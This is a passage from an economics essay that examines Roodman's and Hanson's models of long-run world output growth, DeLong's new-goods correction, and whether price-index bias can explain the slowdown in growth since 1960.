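Roodman's model predicts each observation from the one before it. Korotayev and Malkov instead fitted one curve against time and treated each observation's deviation from it as independent, but a shock in one century changes the starting point for the next. In Roodman's data, world output falls from $198 billion in 1300 to $190 billion in 1400, after the Black Death, and his method predicts output in 1500 from the lower figure.

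Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, had already predicted each population figure from the one before. He used nonlinear least squares, which picks the parameters that minimise the sum of the squared gaps between actual growth rates and those predicted from the population at the start of each interval. His theory implied that B = 1. Using data up to 1960, just before the worldwide fall in birth rates, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

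Roodman objects to the way this method handles errors. Suppose B = 1 and an economy of size 100 grows by 10% over five years. It reaches 110, and because it is now 10% larger, it grows by 11% over the next five years, to 122.1. If good luck adds 10 percentage points in the first five years, the economy reaches 120, then grows by 12% to 134.4. Equally bad luck leaves it at 100, and it then grows to 110. After ten years, the good luck has added 12.3 and the bad luck has taken away only 12.1.

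Over ten years this imbalance is trivial, but over centuries it compounds into a long upper tail. Kremer's method assumes the same kind of symmetrical error for every growth rate, whether the observations are five years apart or thousands of years apart. If his equation is right for five-year gaps, it is therefore slightly wrong for ten-year gaps. Roodman builds his model from infinitely short steps, so the same parameters apply to gaps of any length.

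Roodman used simulation to compare his method with least squares. He generated artificial histories from his own equation with B set to 0.552, sampled them at the same relative spacing as the real data, and applied both methods. His estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for least squares. Least squares overestimated B by 0.019 on average, while his method had almost no bias. Since the histories came from his own equation, his method was bound to do better, but the simulation is useful for showing by how much.

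Roodman's model gives B = 0.56 for population, about half of another of Kremer's estimates, 1.03. The simulation suggests that statistical method is not the main reason for this difference, since a bias of 0.02 is far too small to explain it. The data probably matter more, because Roodman's series continues to 2019, and population growth slowed in the three decades after Kremer's series ended.

### The preferred fit

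Roodman built his output series from Maddison's incomes per head and standard population estimates. He set income at $400 in 10,000 BC and filled the gaps between Maddison's early dates by assuming that income rose and fell with population. This gets some episodes wrong. For example, income per head in his series drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. Because the oldest observations are so uncertain, he gave them about a third of the weight of modern ones.

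Roodman's preferred sample has 35 observations from 10,000 BC to 2019. Fitting the model to it gives B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and a median singularity year of 2047. A statistical test firmly rejects exponential growth with random shocks.

The waiting-time formula nearly reproduces the model's date of 2047. With output of $73.6 trillion in 2019, the fitted parameters imply average growth of 7.1% a year, and 1/(0.552 × 0.071) is about 25 years, which gives 2044. Shocks account for most of the three-year difference because they make typical growth in the model about 6.6%, slightly below the average. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves output 1% below where it started.

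In a plain-language account of the work, Roodman gives a 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047. That range covers only uncertainty about the median. Even if his parameters were exactly right, chance events after 2019 would make the date of the explosion vary, and by his formula nine out of ten explosions would come between about 2039 and 2059. Both ranges assume that his equation is right, as does his estimate that the chance of no explosion is less than one in 10^69.

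He fitted the model to four versions of his data, with these results (the implied growth rates follow from his parameters):

| First observation | Data after 1950 | B (standard error) | Implied growth in 2019 (% a year) | Median singularity year (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | Every year | 0.52 (0.03) | 4.9 | 2060 (9) |
| 1,000,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.63 (0.04) | 8.5 | 2041 (7) |
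| 10,000 BC | Every year | 0.43 (0.04) | 4.4 | 2073 (14) |
| 10,000 BC | Every ten years | 0.55 (0.05) | 7.1 | 2047 (8) |

All four versions put growth in 2019 well above the 3.6% a year that the world economy averaged from 2010 to 2019.

Roodman only mildly prefers the last version. He argues against annual data because they contain business cycles. Output is low after a recession and then recovers quickly, so low output goes with fast growth. This is the reverse of the long-run pattern and lowers the estimate of B. The argument is reasonable, but avoiding annual data makes a large difference, moving the singularity 26 years closer in the data that start in 10,000 BC.

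Roodman's better reason for dropping the three oldest observations is that all are highly speculative and two date from before modern language. In the million-year fit with annual data, reinvestment and depreciation balance at an output of $77 million a year. Output in 1,000,000 BC was only $50 million, so under the model humanity had a 98% chance of never taking off. Roodman suggests that we may be the lucky survivors, or that the model leaves out too much. In the preferred fit, the balance point is $69 million, far below the output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, and depreciation hardly matters.

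The model does much worse on income per head than on total output. Roodman estimates B at 1.70 for world income per head, and the typical simulated history starting in 10,000 BC explodes around 6800 BC. He warns that a one-variable equation suits this measure poorly, because income per head is not itself invested to produce more income per head. This weakness matters here because a new-goods correction changes income per head but not population.

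### Where the model fits badly

Roodman reports that actual output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BC. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the simulated histories differ so much. Of the twenty that Roodman plots, one explodes by 3000 BC, while others have not exploded by AD 5000.

A harder test compares each observation with the distribution that the model predicts from the previous one. If the equation is right, a tenth of the observations should fall in the top tenth of their predicted distributions, a tenth in the next tenth, and so on, and where one observation falls should be unrelated to where the next one does. The preferred fit meets the first condition, though Roodman suspects that 35 observations are too few to reveal a problem. It fails the second, because the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 are progressively higher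 relative to the predictions, and those from 1960 onwards are progressively lower.

Roodman estimated the parameters behind those predictions partly from the events being predicted, so he also refitted the model at each date using only earlier data. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700, output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913, the next two observations, was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used for those fits included the earlier surge. If the model were right, three consecutive results above the 90th percentile among the 14 dates he tested would have about a 1% chance. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past.

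The recent errors are in the other direction. The technical paper describes the observations since 1960 as low, while the plain-language account picks out the four since 1990. The parameters of the preferred fit show how the pattern arises:

| Period | Output at the start (billion 1990 dollars) | Growth implied at the start (% a year) | Actual log growth (% a year) | Typical one-year shock (percentage points) |
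|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 1.6 | 0.016 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1–1000 | 78 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 1820–1870 | 741 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 1,128 | 0.71 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| 1950–1960 | 5,318 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 53,704 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 9.2 |

Compared with the fitted equation, growth was slower in antiquity and the first millennium, much faster from 1870 to 1960, and slower again in the 2010s. The equation implies that growth more than tripled between 1950 and 2010, but growth declined over that period.

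The last column also shows that the model overstates how much growth now varies from year to year. A typical shock of 9 points around average growth of 6% means that annual growth should have been between about −3% and 15% in roughly two years out of three. In Roodman's own annual series, growth since 1950 has never been below −0.7% or above 7.3%. The model's shocks have to be large to fit the big surprises of earlier centuries, and its form makes them grow with the economy. As a result, several decades of disappointing growth can count as moderately bad luck under the model when they may be evidence against the curve. This probably makes the 2047 date look more compatible with recent history than it is.

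### The switch to DeLong's figures

Roodman left DeLong's new-goods correction out of his own series because he could not quantify the gains before 1800. But as a robustness test he fitted the model to DeLong's output figures for 10,000 BC to 2000, and for comparison he cut his own series off in 2000 as well:

| Data | B | Median singularity year |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman's series to 2019 | 0.552 | 2047 |
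| Roodman's series to 2000 | 0.595 | 2031 |
| DeLong's series to 2000 | 0.517 | 2022 |

Leaving out 2000–2019 moved the projected date by 16 years, and switching to DeLong's figures moved it by another nine. The slow growth of those two decades therefore affected the projection more than the choice between the two data sets did.

The nine years may not reflect the correction for new goods, because DeLong published series with and without it, and Roodman does not say which he used. His stated purpose was to check how he had filled in early incomes per head, and the unadjusted series would have been the obvious choice for that. When he compares DeLong's early incomes with Maddison's in a footnote, the figures he quotes ($404, $494 and $512) are also the unadjusted ones. If he used that series, the test does not measure the effect of new goods.

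The estimates themselves suggest that he used the adjusted series. An exponent of 0.517 and a singularity in 2022 are enough to draw a hyperbola backwards from 2000. It implies that output since each earlier date rose by the following factors:

| Rise in output to 2000, starting from | Fitted hyperbola | DeLong's adjusted series | DeLong's unadjusted series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 197,000 | 110,000 | 28,000 |
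| 1 | 6,300 | 2,200 | 560 |
| 1000 | 1,700 | 1,200 | 290 |
| 1500 | 460 | 700 | 180 |
| 1800 | 87 | 234 | 59 |

The adjusted series is much closer to the hyperbola for the first four dates. The unadjusted series is closer for 1800, but Roodman's own data also show unusually low output around then relative to the long-run curve. His fit to those data up to 2000 has output rising 25-fold from 1820, whereas it actually rose 50-fold. The same fit overstates the rise since the year 1 by a factor of 2.4. The adjusted series differs from the hyperbola at the same points and by similar amounts, whereas the unadjusted series would differ from it by a factor of 11 in the year 1.

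The exponents also fit this reading. When the two-period method compares growth from 5000 BC to the year 1 with growth from 1950 to 2000, it gives an exponent of 0.57 for Roodman's series, 0.56 for DeLong's unadjusted series and 0.50 for the adjusted one. Switching from Roodman's series to the unadjusted one should therefore have changed the exponent very little, but Roodman's estimate fell by 0.08.

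So the test probably did include the correction, perhaps without Roodman intending it to. In *Modeling-Human-Trajectory*, he says a spreadsheet in his code archive shows how he constructed the data, so that spreadsheet should show whether the correction was included.

Even then, the comparison would be a poor test of the correction, because DeLong's series also differs from Roodman's in its early incomes and in the dates it covers. A shift of nine years is also about the size of the standard error on the preferred date. A clean test would fit the model to both of DeLong's series, which differ only in the correction. The two-period method makes this comparison crudely, and over the longest span it gave a difference of only two years.

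### Raising and lowering the early figures

Another of Roodman's robustness tests comes closer to isolating the effect of a correction, although he designed it to study measurement error. He took margins of error from a database that climate modellers use. The margins are 100% for 10,000 BC, 75% for the year 1, 25% for 1700, 5% for 1900 and 1% for 2000, with values in between for other dates. He multiplied each output figure by e^(−h), where h is the margin written as a decimal (0.75 for 75%), and fitted the model again. This divides output in 10,000 BC by 2.7 and leaves output in 2000 almost unchanged.

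Lowering early output raises measured growth, just as a new-goods correction does, and in this test nothing else about the data changes. The margins imply these correction rates:

| Period | Correction rate in Roodman's test (points a year) | DeLong's correction rate (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC–1 | 0.0025 | 0 |
| 1–1700 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 1700–1900 | 0.10 | 0 until 1800, then 0.69 |
| 1900–2000 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

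The rate for the years 1 to 1700 is within the range that seemed possible for early new goods. That range runs from 0.013 points a year, if new goods made up a tenth of spending by 1800, to 0.087 points, if they made up half. The test is therefore a reasonable approximation of a correction for the gains that Roodman thought DeLong had missed.

Lowering the early figures reduced the exponent to 0.49 and delayed the median singularity year by only three years, to 2050. Two-period arithmetic gives a similar expected delay of about five years, since each extra doubling of output between the early and late periods delayed the singularity by about 3.6 years, and a factor of 2.7 is 1.4 doublings.

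Roodman also ran the test in the opposite direction, multiplying output by e^h. This raises early output and reduces measured growth, as would correcting for the understated inflation that Robert Gordon found in price indexes for American clothing and rents. The exponent rose to 0.62 and the date moved earlier, to 2043.

Each change shifts the exponent by a little more than one standard error and the projected date by half a standard error or less. The choice among Roodman's four samples moves the date by up to 32 years. Moderate gains from new goods before 1800 would therefore be hard to detect in the projected date, even if economists could measure them.

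The test is reassuring only about errors that run in one direction and shrink smoothly towards the present. An isolated error could distort the result more, as multiplying the figure for 5000 BC by eight did in the two-period comparison. The test is also a weak guide to the effect of large modern corrections, because it adds only about 15% to the growth of output between 1800 and 2000, whereas DeLong's correction multiplies that growth by four.

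## Whether corrected data favour smooth acceleration or separate growth phases

Roodman's model, like the simpler hyperbolas, assumes that one equation holds throughout history and that growth speeds up continuously as the economy gets bigger. Many writers instead describe a few long eras of fairly steady growth, separated by an agricultural and an industrial revolution. If they are right, the scale exponent averages over eras that have little in common, and extending the curve to a singularity year makes little sense. New-goods corrections can affect the choice between these views because some add growth suddenly and others gradually.

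### Hanson's growth phases

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, wrote a formula for history as a series of steady phases. Robin Hanson, an economist, took DeLong's output series, replaced its oldest figures and extended it back to two million BC. In the simpler version of his model, world output is a sum of terms that each grow at a constant rate:

Y = a₁ · 2^(t/d₁) + a₂ · 2^(t/d₂) + …

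Here t is time in years, and each term has doubling time d and size a when t is zero. A term with a short doubling time is negligible at first but eventually outgrows the others, and output then grows at close to that term's rate. Output never becomes infinite, because every term is exponential.

Hanson needed four terms because three fit the data visibly much worse. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no obvious era. He thinks it is needed only because a plain sum switches between growth rates too quickly to match the slow start of industrial growth.

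His other version lets the speed of each transition vary. It combines an older term x and a newer term y in a constant-elasticity form:

(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When a is large, output switches abruptly to whichever term is larger, and when a is close to zero the switch is very slow. Hanson estimates a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which is a sharp transition. He finds this sensible because the two competed for land and labour. For industry he estimates 0.094, which is a very gradual transition, and he suggests that farming and industry each made the other more productive. This version needs only three terms. His revision of May 2000 gives these results:

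| Phase | Doubling time, sum of four terms (years) | Became the largest term | Doubling time, constant-elasticity version (years) | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 | – | 224,000 | – |
| Farming | 860 | 4700 BC | 909 | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 | 1903 | 6.3 | 2020 |

A later version by Hanson keeps both the constant-elasticity form and the sum of four terms. Its abstract says that each phase grew a hundred times faster than the one before. For industry, this is true only in the constant-elasticity form, which gives an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, far shorter than any the world economy has achieved. In the sum of four terms, industry grows 57 times as fast as farming.

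Hanson also fitted a hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. Its average error was 10%, compared with 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the constant-elasticity version. The sum misses some output figures by much more than 1.8%. For example, with the doubling times and dates in the table, the sum rises 3.8-fold between 1500 and 1800, whereas DeLong's series rises 3.0-fold. The reported errors therefore seem to be errors in the logarithm of output. If so, a 10% error for the year 1 means missing output by a factor of about seven, and a 1.8% error means missing it by about 40%.

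The hyperbola clearly fitted worse, but it had at most three adjustable numbers, while each of Hanson's versions had eight. It also had to fit two million years of data, whereas Roodman's preferred sample starts in 10,000 BC.

The evidence for the hunting phase is particularly thin. Hanson used population estimates of 10,000 for two million BC and half a million for 750,000 BC. Roodman notes that the earlier estimate comes from genetic evidence about the ancestors of modern people, who may have been only part of the population then alive. The source for the later estimate appears to contain an arithmetic error, since its figures for inhabited area and population density imply 9.65 million people.

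Roodman also points out that a sum of exponentials, taken literally, implies that the processes behind every later revolution already existed among our ape-like ancestors and grew steadily from tiny beginnings. If the industrial term is extended backwards, its output would have supported about one person in 1400 and a meaningless fraction of a person before that. Hanson suggests a more plausible mechanism, in which a new kind of growth becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size or density. The growth rate would then still depend on the size of the economy, as in a hyperbola, but it would rise in steps.

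### What DeLong's correction adds to the phases

Hanson worked from DeLong's adjusted series. He reports that output rose 37-fold between 1900 and 2000, which matches that series, whereas output in the unadjusted series rose 19-fold.

The correction does not change the doubling times for hunting and farming, because DeLong's factor is constant before 1800, but it does change the doubling time for industry. At the adjusted growth rate for 1950–2000, output doubles in 15.0 years, compared with 17.7 years at the unadjusted rate. The adjusted figure matches Hanson's doubling time for industry, which he announced in *Long-Run Growth Trends* in June 1998, shortly after DeLong finished his estimates.

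Hanson noticed that the number of scientific journals had also doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He took this as weak evidence that specialised science was what was new in industrial growth. The match is less close if output's doubling time is 17.7 years.

DeLong's correction factor stays flat until 1800 and then doubles every 100 years. Multiplying any output series by it therefore adds a sudden, permanent increase in the growth rate at 1800, which is the kind of change a phase model is designed to detect. In the constant-elasticity version, industrial growth had added about nine doublings of output by 2000, and two of those come from DeLong's fourfold factor.

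The correction also makes one of Hanson's tests easier to pass. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the best sum of four terms predicted that output would rise 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold rise in the adjusted series. The correction accounts for a factor of two in the adjusted rise, and because DeLong spread it evenly over time, a model that extends steady growth rates should predict that part well. The constant-elasticity version, which Hanson prefers, predicted only a 22-fold rise.

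Even so, the correction does not fully account for the industrial break. Roodman's data include no correction, and output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was still much higher than his model predicted from earlier data. Hanson's fitted sum also understates the jump at 1800. Its growth rises only from about 0.8% a year in 1750–1800 to 1.1% in 1800–1850, whereas growth in the adjusted series more than doubles. The correction may have affected the dates and speeds of the modern phases more than whether separate phases are needed. Fitting Hanson's model to the unadjusted series would show whether it still needs the 58-year term.

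Growth since 2000 has been slower than either version implies. For the 2010s, the sum predicts growth of about 4.5% a year and the constant-elasticity version about 5.4%. Growth in Roodman's series was 3.5%, or 4.2% if DeLong's correction rate continued. The hyperbola did worse, since its predicted output had already become infinite by then.

### The data behind other fits

AI Impacts found a scale exponent of 0.5 to 0.75 using the unadjusted series, so DeLong's correction does not explain the result. AI Impacts also describes growth as rising "roughly linearly" with the size of the economy, which would mean an exponent of 1. But it projects that an economy growing at 1% a year would reach infinity in about 200 years, which requires an exponent of 0.5 under the waiting-time formula. An exponent of 1 would give 100 years.

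The AI Impacts result is consistent with either smooth acceleration or separate growth phases. It comes from a graph of doubling times against output, and separate phases would also produce an upward trend in growth, because each phase has higher output and faster growth than the last. Hanson drew a similar graph from the adjusted series and saw a rough staircase.

Johansen and Sornette projected a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, by fitting a curve to United Nations population figures for the years 0 to 1998. Corrections to output cannot change that date because it comes from population data. The curve has waves that become shorter as the singularity approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. It is a compromise between smooth acceleration and separate growth phases, since growth surges and slackens around a rising trend. A separate fit to the Dow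 Jones share index gave 2053.

For world output they used DeLong's estimates, which Hanson had given them. They do not say which version they received, but it was probably the adjusted one, since Hanson used it himself. They fixed the singularity at 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn, rather than estimating its date from these data, and judged that the curves described the data "quite satisfactorily".

Their output test also has a technical weakness. The fit depends on the currency unit, because they assumed that the logarithm of output, rather than output itself, follows a power of the time remaining. Between the years 1 and 2000, the logarithm of unadjusted output rises 2.5-fold when output is measured in billions of dollars, but only 1.25-fold in single dollars.

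The published fits therefore use quite different data:

| Fit | Data | New-goods correction | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | DeLong's output, with other prehistoric figures | Yes | Three or four steady phases |
| AI Impacts | DeLong's output, plus 2013 | No | Exponent of 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Korotayev and Malkov | Maddison's output, years 1 to 1973 | No | Exponent of 0.5, singularity in 2006 |
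| Roodman | Output based mainly on Maddison | No | Exponent of 0.55, singularity in 2047 |
| Johansen and Sornette | United Nations population | Not applicable | Accelerating waves, singularity in 2052 |

Hanson's model, which has separate growth phases, is the only one in the table that its author fitted to corrected output. The correction may not have produced the phases, because Hanson also used a different kind of model and a much longer period. But his low errors and AI Impacts' smooth trend come from different data, so they don't necessarily conflict.

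### How much the early data can show

Smooth acceleration and separate growth phases both imply that growth sped up during the industrial revolution, but only smooth acceleration implies that it was already speeding up over the preceding millennia. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argues that the data are too weak to show this earlier acceleration. He examines Kremer's claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the first farmers until the twentieth century, and concludes that a single transition around the industrial revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

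When Garfinkel fits the growth equation to population figures up to 1700, the confidence interval for the exponent runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, and values only slightly below Roodman's estimate for the whole series. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because he considers the population figures unreliable.

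Garfinkel also looked at studies that use radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population. They often show a burst of growth within a particular millennium, which the researchers typically attribute to the start of intensive agriculture in that region. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on the work, is not persuaded, because the bursts come at different times in different places and in most cases farming had begun earlier. He argues that random shocks around a smoothly accelerating trend would produce similar bursts. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question.

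Christiano also objects that three exponentials need more adjustable numbers than a hyperbola and fit the data after 1500 terribly. He thinks growth clearly accelerated continuously in that period, but acknowledges that it has slowed in recent decades. Garfinkel replies that a worldwide transition need not look like a sum of exponentials, because industry spread unevenly. He adds that crops from the Americas, such as potatoes and maize, probably caused much of the population growth after 1500. If so, some of the apparent acceleration before industrialization came from a one-off event.

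They agree that the early figures are poor. Christiano says that if the population estimate for the year 1 were wrong by a factor of just 1.5, the evidence of acceleration between 10,000 BC and 1500 would disappear. DeLong's unadjusted output figures support this. Growth averages 0.039% a year from 10,000 BC to the year 1 and 0.077% from then to 1500. If output in the year 1 was 1.5 times as high, those rates become 0.043% and 0.050%.

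A plausible correction for new goods matters much less than the uncertainty in the population figures. Adding 0.013 percentage points a year from 1000 onwards raises average annual growth between the years 1 and 1500 from 0.077% to 0.081%. Better estimates of the variety of goods in early periods would therefore not settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or in separate phases until the population figures improve.

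Roodman replies to Garfinkel that rejecting Kremer's exponent of 1 does not rule out a singularity, because any constant exponent above zero is enough to produce one. This is correct, but it is not evidence that the exponent was above zero before 1700, and Garfinkel's interval allows for a value of zero or less.

The word "constant" also matters. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of output. Growth then speeds up forever, and the exponent measured at any moment is

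1 / ln Y

which is positive but falls towards zero as output rises. This is doubly exponential growth, one of the patterns described earlier that never reach infinity. Forethought notes that Ray Kurzweil, whose name is closely linked with the idea of a technological singularity, thought that long-run data already showed this pattern.

Population figures need no price index. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds both smooth acceleration and a separate growth phase in them. Population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and then gradually accelerated. Around 1700 it switched to hyperbolic growth, which extrapolates to a singularity in 2030, although Yakovenko expects population to peak then instead. He attributes the switch to the industrial revolution and fossil fuels. The timing fits this explanation poorly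 because, as Garfinkel points out, coal did not matter much until the nineteenth century.

Productivity may also have grown in phases. *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) finds that it rises by a fixed amount each year, not a fixed percentage, and that this amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) reports that professional forecasts fit this pattern better than exponential growth.

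A new-goods correction could change both results, because productivity estimates also depend on price indexes. Suppose productivity in the official figures starts at 100 and rises by 2 a year. After 50 years it is 200 and growing by 1% a year. With DeLong's correction rate, it would instead reach 282 and be growing by 1.69% a year. The annual increase would have risen from 2.7 to 4.8 instead of staying at 2.

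### Which corrections favour which view

A correction can favour separate phases by making growth steadier within each era or by making the change between eras more abrupt. It can favour smooth acceleration by spreading the increase in growth over a longer time. The main candidates have these effects:

| Correction | Effect on the pattern | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The same fraction of measured growth at every date | Steady phases stay steady and a hyperbola stays a hyperbola | Neither |
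| The same number of percentage points at every date | Steady phases stay steady, but a hyperbola loses its exact shape | Phases, though less distinct ones |
| DeLong's constant rate from 1800 | Growth jumps in 1800 | Phases |
| Small gains before 1800, rising gradually afterwards | The industrial break becomes less abrupt | Smooth acceleration |
| DeLong's rate with basic needs exempt | The correction grows as people become richer | Smooth acceleration |
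| Gains concentrated between 1870 and 1940 | Growth rises earlier and is then steadier | Phases |

Adding the same number of percentage points to growth at every date makes the phases less distinct, because it raises slow growth proportionally more. In Hanson's sum of four terms, adding 0.05 percentage points a year to the growth rates of both farming and industry would reduce the ratio of industry's rate to farming's from 57 to 36.

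DeLong's version supports separate phases most directly, but its sudden start is also its least realistic feature. Exempting basic needs removes most of the jump, because it makes the correction much smaller in the nineteenth century. But in Robert Gordon's account of the American evidence, most of the missing gains came between 1870 and 1940. Adding them would raise growth in the early twentieth century relative to the decades after 1950 and make the industrial era look more like a single steady phase. The effect on world output is less clear, since most countries probably gained later.

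Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with smooth acceleration, and suggests that perfect records might show some periods of smooth acceleration and some separate growth phases. Correcting for new goods leaves this ambiguity largely unresolved. The corrections could considerably change the timing and sharpness of the industrial break, but most output growth before 1800 came from population growth, which they do not affect.

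## Whether measurement error can explain the slowdown since 1960

On a hyperbolic curve, growth speeds up as output rises. World output roughly tripled between the 1960s and the 1990s, but its growth slowed. AI Impacts judges that growth has fallen far behind the long-run trend, and Roodman's model also predicted more output after 1960 than was recorded. One defence of the curve is that growth kept accelerating, but statisticians missed it because more and more progress consisted of new and better goods.

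### How much growth statisticians would have to have missed

DeLong's output figures give these rates of log growth:

| Decade | Unadjusted growth (% a year) | Adjusted growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.7 | 4.4 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Growth falls by 1.7 percentage points between the 1960s and the 1990s in both series, because DeLong's correction adds the same 0.69 points in every decade. His figures for 1995 and 2000 are projections, but the fall is slightly larger, at 1.9 points, if the series end in 1990.

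Measurement error can explain the slowdown only if the bias in price indexes grew. If the indexes missed 1 percentage point of growth a year in the 1960s, they must have missed 2.7 points a year in the 1990s for true growth to have stayed constant. Even then, a constant growth rate would make output growth exponential, not hyperbolic. Under hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 0.56, the value the unadjusted series gives over the longest span, a tripling of output should have raised the growth rate from 5.0% to about 9.3%, so the bias would have had to rise by about six points.

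That is a harsh test because growth in the 1960s was well above the long-run curve. Roodman's preferred fit is an easier test, but it still implies growth of at least 6.0% a year in the 2010s, 2.5 percentage points more than the data show.

World population growth fell from 2.0% a year in the 1960s to 1.7% in the 1990s. This accounts for about a fifth of the fall in output growth and does not depend on how prices are measured. The rest is slower growth in income per head, from 3.0% to 1.6% a year, which errors in price indexes could in principle explain.

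Digital technology is unlikely to explain most of the slowdown, because about 1.3 of the 1.7 points had gone by the 1970s, when hardly anyone owned a computer. The growth of services is a better candidate for that decade. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, cite Zvi Griliches's finding that the American slowdown after 1973 was concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure, as well as Robert Gordon's alternative explanation that growth between 1920 and 1970 had been unusually strong. Much of the detailed research on changes in the bias starts later, so it cannot settle what happened in the 1970s.

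### Estimates of the bias in official statistics

In 1995 the US Senate appointed five economists, led by Michael Boskin, to estimate how far the consumer price index overstated increases in the cost of living. They reviewed existing studies and used their own judgement where evidence was thin. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) put the bias at 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. It gave 1.3 points for the years before 1996, because statisticians had introduced an error into the index formula in 1978 and had only just fixed it.

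Only 0.6 of the 1.1 points came from new products and better quality. The other 0.5 arose because the index missed some of the savings shoppers made by switching to cheaper goods or cheaper shops. Even the full 1.3 points is less than the required increase of 1.7 points. So even if the index had been perfect in the 1960s and had since developed all the bias the commission found, correcting it would not be enough to keep growth constant.

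Later reviews found less bias. In 1999, four of the commission's members gave new estimates of 0.73 to 0.90 points. Moulton (2018), in *The Measurement of Output, Prices, and Productivity*, estimates 0.85 points and sees no evidence that the bias had worsened since 1996. Some of the improvement came from a new formula that allows for consumers switching between similar items, so that part does not show that statisticians had become better at valuing new goods. Moulton also cites a study by Mark Bils that found a quality bias of 2 points a year for durable goods, about twice the commission's figure. *Inflation and Price Measurement* (Money and Banking, 2018) gives a total bias of about 0.5 points for the broader index of consumer spending used in the national accounts.

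Byrne and his coauthors asked whether the bias had increased after 2004, when American productivity growth slowed for a second time. They replaced official price indexes for computers and communications equipment with ones from detailed research, made rougher corrections for software and specialised equipment, and added spending on intangible investments such as staff training. They found that the official index for computers had become less accurate, understating the annual fall in prices by 8 percentage points in 1995–2004 and 12 in 2004–2014. But American factories made far fewer computers by then. Computers and communications equipment fell from 2.9% of business output in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014, so the errors mattered less for American growth.

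Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, study what happens when a rival's better product drives an old one off the market. Statisticians usually assume that the price change from the old product to the new one matched the average for products that survived. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of products rise in price by 4%, existing makers improve another 10%, and rivals replace the last 10% with better products. Adjusted for quality, prices in the last two groups fall by 6%. True inflation is 2%, but leaving out the replaced products gives 2.9%, so measured growth is 0.9 percentage points too low.

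The estimate of this effect for the whole American economy assumes that new products come from new plants, a term that includes shops and restaurants. If those products are better than the official figures imply, older plants should lose market share. Feenstra's variety formula then converts that loss into missing growth. More than 60% of the missing growth comes from hotels, restaurants and retail, possibly because national chains were opening new branches. The assumption about new plants is strong, since existing plants can also launch new products.

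Two more recent American studies disagree about whether official figures overstate or understate inflation. *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2026) compares consumer prices with producer and import prices for the same products. In fast-changing industries, the consumer indexes show less inflation, which suggests that the producer indexes miss improvements in quality. According to a Becker Friedman Institute summary, official figures understate manufacturing productivity growth by about 0.8 percentage points a year, and by 1.6 points for durable goods. But manufacturing is only about a tenth of the American economy.

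In *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026) cover nearly the whole period since 1960 and find the opposite bias. From about 200 categories of consumer spending, they select those in which people spend less when the relative price rises, as their model predicts if the prices are accurate. They then infer the overall price level from these categories' prices and share of total spending. If that share falls by more than the prices can explain, other goods must have become better or cheaper.

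By this method, official figures understated inflation by an average of 0.3 to 1.0 points a year between 1959 and 2019. The bias was close to zero until American statisticians began using hedonic adjustments for quality. Argente and his coauthors suggest that the official figures now give too much weight to categories with falling prices, partly because new products are hard to classify. A tablet could count as a television, a computer or a phone. The result depends on whether the selected categories have accurate prices, but if it is right, correcting the data would make the slowdown larger.

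A new study of Sears catalogues also makes the slowdown look worse. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) reports that two MIT researchers used AI to extract product features from millions of listings. They find that, adjusted for quality, American consumption of goods rose 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold in existing figures. The difference is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year and is especially large before the Second World War. This conflicts with Gordon's earlier work on clothing in the same catalogues, which found that official indexes had understated inflation.

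These are the estimates by period, with a negative number where official figures overstate growth:

| Study | What it covers in the United States | Growth missed (points a year) | Did the bias rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boskin Commission and Moulton | Consumer prices | 1.3 before 1996, 1.1 in 1996, 0.85 in 2018 | No |
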